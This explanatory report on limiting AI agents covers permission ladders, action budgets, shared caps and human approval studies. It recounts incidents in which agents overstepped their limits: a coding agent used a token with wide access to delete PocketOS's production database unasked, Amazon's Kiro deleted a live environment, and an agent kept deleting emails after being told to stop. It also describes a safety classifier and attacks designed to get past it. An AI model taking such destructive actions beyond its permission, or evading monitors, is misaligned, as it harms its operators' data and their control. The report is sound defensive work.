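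A new version may handle refunds better and complaints worse, and it may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Operators can run the old and new versions several times on the same stored tasks and report the results for each type of task. Rare types need their own quota, because if 1 enquiry in 200 concerns a medical product, 1,000 random trial tasks will include only about five.

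People are likely to check a new agent's work less closely as they come to trust it, so they can reverse fewer of its actions even when it makes just as many mistakes. Independently reviewing its work at a steady rate corrects for this, and keeping a control group on the old version for several weeks shows whether early enthusiasm lasts. Attackers adapt too, so operators need to keep adding new attacks to their tests.

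**One model in many products.** The software company Cognition said it was adding Astra to its coding agent, Devin, on the day the model launched. A model developer's trial can't cover the instructions and tools of every such product, so each company should run its own canary before switching. The developer should keep the old model available in the meantime, despite the cost, and pool reports of harm from all the products. A company whose product does 500 tasks a day would see a 1-in-10,000 fault about once every 20 days and might dismiss it as an isolated mistake, but pooled reports from 20 such companies would show about one a day.

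A trial can contain an agent only if the agent can't act beyond the trial's limits, so operators need to enforce those limits with controls outside the agent and keep a way to stop the agent.

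## Granting an AI agent permissions in steps and capping its actions

Operators limit an agent mainly through permissions, which the systems around it check before carrying out its requests. Written instructions are a weaker limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how an agent that a safety researcher had told to "confirm before acting" began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Without permission to delete messages, it could not have done this.

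### A ladder of permissions

An operator can widen an agent's permissions in five steps as evidence about it accumulates. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving up | Event that moves it back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Open the files and records its task needs, but no passwords or keys | Accurate answers on past tasks, and complete logs | It opens unrelated material, and loses access until someone investigates |
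| Propose changes | Draft changes that a person carries out | 300 proposals that experts checked in detail, none of them dangerous | A proposal that would have done serious harm |
| Act with approval | Carry out a change once a person agrees | 3,000 actions without serious harm, and reviewers who catch most of the bad requests planted to test them | An attempt to act without approval or to do more than the person approved |
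| Act alone within caps | Make reversible changes, up to a set number an hour | Three months of ordinary work, and drills in which staff stopped the agent and undid its changes | An unexplained rise to the cap, or a change that staff could not undo |
| Act alone more widely | Work in more systems with higher caps, but still ask before irreversible actions | Regular checks of a random sample, to keep this step | Any event listed above |

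By the 3/p rule, 300 clean proposals suggest that fewer than 1 in 100 are dangerous, and 3,000 clean actions suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent that takes 500 actions a day could still do serious harm every other day. Even after staff let it act with some independence, it needs caps, and they need a way to undo its work.

Read-only access also carries risks. An agent that reads customer records can pass them on if it can also send messages, and one that finds a password in a file may gain access nobody meant to give it.

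The same agent can have different levels of permission for different work. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a framework for agents that manage software across many machines, lets an agent read anywhere without asking. The agent may change development machines on its own, must notify staff when it changes the staging system (a realistic test copy), and needs approval to change production. It needs approval to delete anything in development or staging, and it cannot delete anything in production.

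Evidence about an agent applies to the version that produced it, so an agent should go back at least one step when it gets a new model, tool or set of instructions. An agent that takes 100 actions a day needs a month to complete 3,000, so if its developer updates it every few weeks, it might never get past the approval step. Running the new version on stored tasks can replace some of the evidence within days.

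A person should decide when to give an agent more permissions, but a program can reduce them immediately. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example in the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a program called a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

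Organisations should set the permission steps centrally. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing and security, explained only 2%. If each employee chooses, an agent's freedom will probably depend more on that person's habits than on the risk of the task.

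### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, kept its production database with the hosting company Railway. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the database with a single command. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a step towards that.

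The agent found a Railway access token, a password for programs, in a file on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed.

The agent then sent one request, "volumeDelete", to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway commands. A volume is the storage that holds a database's files. The API checked the token and deleted the volume immediately. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, this took nine seconds. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could have cancelled the deletion.

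Crane published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging system. The explanation is plausible, but the model generated it afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

The two companies describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the same volume, so they disappeared with it and left him with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" on the website, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster copies at another site. Crane could not restore anything himself, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered all of it.

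Railway already knew that its API lacked the 48-hour delay. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said, and that the recovery period applied only to deletions through the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

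No useful rate limit would have prevented the loss, because a single action was enough to cause it. The same was true of the deletion that began Amazon's October 2025 outage. The table shows the likely effect of other controls.

| Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Alert to staff after any deletion | None, since the deletion finished before anyone could have read the alert |
| Token that covers only the staging system | The request to delete a production volume should have failed |
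| Approval before any production deletion | Depends on whether the request named the production database, and whether the person read it |
| 48-hour recoverable deletion | Full recovery, since Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes |
| Backups under a separate credential | Loss of only the data added since the last backup |

A token with narrow permissions would have been the simplest protection, but it depends on every customer choosing the right permissions. Recoverable deletion is the better default for a hosting company because it protects customers who grant too much access.

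Railway's remedy covers only some ways of destroying data. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased data with a command inside the database. Railway replied that this was very different from the PocketOS case, where the agent had deleted the volume. An agent with the database password could therefore cause the same loss without triggering the 48-hour delay. The delay can also run out over a weekend, since a volume deleted at 6 p.m. on Friday is gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday.

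### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro incident

An interruption at Amazon in December 2025 also involved an agent with wide access, but Amazon and the press disagree about its cause. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. According to The Standard, the Financial Times said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator and that Amazon did not require a second person to review their changes.

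Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual work. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give a duration in its statement.

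The newspaper also reported a second incident. In a published statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder quotes a narrower reply, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that something happened.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about events. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but its spokesperson called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an AI attempted it. However, an engineer with the same role might have chosen a less destructive fix, and Amazon has not shown otherwise. It says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures.

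Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for production access, which would make sense under either account of the incident. In both this incident and PocketOS's, the agent used permissions that a person had set up for other purposes. If each agent has its own credential, an operator can see what the agent may do and reduce its access without locking out its user.

### How closely people check an agent's requests

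Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the individual actions they are asked about. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have stopped barely more commands than the classifier alone.

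Anthropic published these results when it made the classifier the default for most customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than someone protecting a company's own database. In a further test, the evaluation firm Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production.

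Independent surveys also suggest that many people do not look closely at what they approve. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among people who reviewed code carefully. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to come only from heavy users hearing of more incidents and approving more requests.

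In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so people may be less careful than they say.

Yan tested 113 people outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of these extra actions. Others first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and approved 67% of the extra actions the assistant asked about.

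Rules set in advance gave weaker protection in this test, largely because people postponed the decision. Yan randomly assigned only part of the sample, then recruited extra participants for the group with rules. Some participants may also have welcomed the assistant's extra actions, and nearly everyone allowed it to call the airport about the flight.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script does not show what the script contains.

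These findings weaken an approval record as evidence for giving an agent more permissions. Suppose people approve 3,000 actions and refuse none. If they would have caught every harmful request, the rate of harmful requests is probably below 1 in 1,000. If they would have caught only 13.6%, the rate is probably below about 1 in 140. An operator can measure how much reviewers catch by planting bad requests, as Anthropic did, and can have experts examine a random sample of approved actions afterwards. Few organisations could do this today, since only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

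### How autonomy grows with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them, even if no one has planned the steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

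Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this view where safety is concerned. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the next was that the agent was slow or doing too much. Watching works for mistakes that develop over minutes, such as a badly planned redesign, but nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

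### Approval, delay and recoverable deletion

The three controls differ mainly in how long a person has to notice a mistake.

| Control | Time to notice | Cost when the agent is right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Seconds, before the action | An interruption for every request | Tired reviewers and unclear requests |
| Delay | The time in the queue, perhaps 15 minutes | Every action happens later | Urgent actions, and mistakes found after the queue clears |
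| Recoverable deletion | Perhaps 48 hours, after the action | Extra storage | Effects outside the system, and mistakes found too late |

Suppose an agent requests 100 wrong deletions in a year. If reviewers catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 go through. If deletions are recoverable instead, and staff or customers notice 90% of the wrong ones within the recovery period, 10 become permanent and no one is interrupted. Using both review and recoverable deletion would leave about 9. The 90% is an assumption and may be too high for rarely used data, which is safer with a recovery period of a month than one of two days.

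*Parallax* (2026) proposes that a system save the state of a file or database before an agent overwrites or deletes it, so that staff can restore it. The paper acknowledges that this cannot reverse effects on the outside world and recommends human approval for actions that cause them.

Approval is best kept for the few actions that can be neither delayed nor reversed, and the request should make mistakes easy to see. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the reviewer receives the agent's reason and a preview of what would change, and the approval covers only that exact action and then expires. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This offers some support for previews, but the survey can't show that the comparisons made developers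 more careful.

Reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the important ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents, assuming that each request makes a person more likely to approve the next one. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new recipients, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the system allowed without asking.

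### Budgets for each class of action

A single cap on all actions is either too tight for harmless ones or too loose for dangerous ones. An agent may need to look up 500 orders an hour, but 500 permanent deletions an hour could ruin the company. Operators can instead give each class of action its own budget. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the basic rule that agents may take reversible actions alone while they stay within budget, and a person reviews irreversible ones first.

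For the customer-service agents of an online shop, the budgets might look like this:

| Class | Example | Budget for all agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up an order | 5,000 an hour |
| Easy to reverse | Change a delivery date | 300 an hour |
| Expensive to reverse | Refund a customer | $2,000 an hour |
| Irreversible | Permanently delete a customer's records | None without a person's approval |

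The refund budget limits total dollars because a limit on the size of each payment is easy to evade. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the system had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when it had one.

Another design gives every action a score and limits the sum. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military agents, scores each action from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible. If ι(a) is the score of action a, the agent has used up

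I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

after t actions. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent needs fresh human authorisation. This catches a slow build-up of slightly harmful actions that would each pass alone. But if a record edit scores 0.01 and a permanent deletion scores 1, an agent with a budget of 1 can make either 100 edits or one deletion. Setting the budget below 1 blocks the deletion but also stops the agent after fewer than 100 edits. Separate budgets avoid this problem, and an operator can still use a combined score as an extra limit.

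All these designs depend on classifying actions correctly. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a production database may use the same command. In the PocketOS case, a budget that relied on the agent's own description might have counted the deletion as a harmless change to staging. The system that holds the data should therefore classify each action by what it would affect.

Reversible changes can also combine into irreversible ones. An agent that cannot delete a record might overwrite every field in it. An agent that can make only recoverable deletions could shorten the recovery period from 30 days to zero and then delete the record. Changes to backups, recovery periods and the budgets themselves belong in the irreversible class.

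### Caps for a group of agents

Limits on separate agents add up just as limits on separate accounts do. If a company runs 200 agents, each limited to 5 deletions an hour, together they can make 1,000 deletions an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. If staff take two hours to stop them, the agents can make 2,000 deletions. At a cost of $50 for each wrong deletion, the company could lose $100,000.

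The earlier calculation for a single process can also be used to set a shared cap. If the company can bear a loss of $5,000, the whole group may make 100 deletions in the two hours, or 50 an hour. This is a twentieth of what the separate limits allow.

Dividing 50 deletions an hour equally among 200 agents would give each agent only one every four hours. It is better to let all the agents draw on the same allowance and still limit each one to 5 an hour. Without that limit, one faulty agent could use up the whole allowance and block the other 199, instead of taking at most a tenth.

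The shared cap matters most when agents fail together. If only 2 of the 200 agents malfunctioned, their individual limits would cap the damage at 20 deletions in two hours. But agents in a group often share a model, instructions and data, so one bad instruction could lead all of them to delete the wrong records at the same time.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) compares checking each action separately with giving all actions a shared risk budget. The separate checks approved every action, but the group as a whole exceeded its risk limit by up to 48 times. The shared budget kept every run within the limit as long as the system deducted the right amount for each action. The paper leaves open how to set those amounts.

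The shared counter must also reserve part of the allowance before each action. Otherwise, if one deletion remains and 200 agents check the counter at the same moment, all of them may go ahead. The operator also needs a way to suspend every agent of a given kind at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the authority to do this as a right that the organisation assigns to someone in advance.

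### The objection that caps remove the speed

Companies use agents because they work quickly, but a limit of 50 deletions an hour might leave 200 agents no more productive than a few people. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that having to click to approve actions "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) acknowledges that tighter containment also reduces what an agent can do.

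Requiring approval for irreversible actions often causes few interruptions, because such actions are rare. Anthropic's February study examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need approval about four times a day. However, the figure relies on an AI model's classification, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where saved versions make work easy to undo. An agent that emails customers all day would need approval far more often.

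Caps can also make an agent faster by replacing approvals. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* gives the example of OpenAI's Codex, which can run in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. Codex can then work without asking for approval because the sandbox limits the damage it can do. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. But the customers who chose it may already have been more productive, and more changes do not necessarily mean more useful work.

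If a cap holds up legitimate work, the operator can reduce the cost of each mistake instead of accepting a larger loss. Suppose making deletions recoverable cuts the cost of a wrong one from $50 to $2 of staff time. The company can then tolerate 2,500 wrong deletions, or 1,250 an hour over two hours. The 200 agents could not make that many under their original limits, so the shared cap would no longer slow them down.

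A person can approve a large one-off job as a batch. If an agent has to remove 10,000 expired records, the person can review the list and the rule that produced it, then grant a permission that covers only that job and expires when it ends. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which may mean that people examine plans more carefully than single actions, though it could also mean that plans contain more to disagree with.

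Some work, such as trading shares or blocking payments that look fraudulent, is irreversible but too frequent and urgent for a person to review each action. An operator can still cap the total loss, but the cap will sometimes halt good work on the busiest days, when stopping does the most harm.
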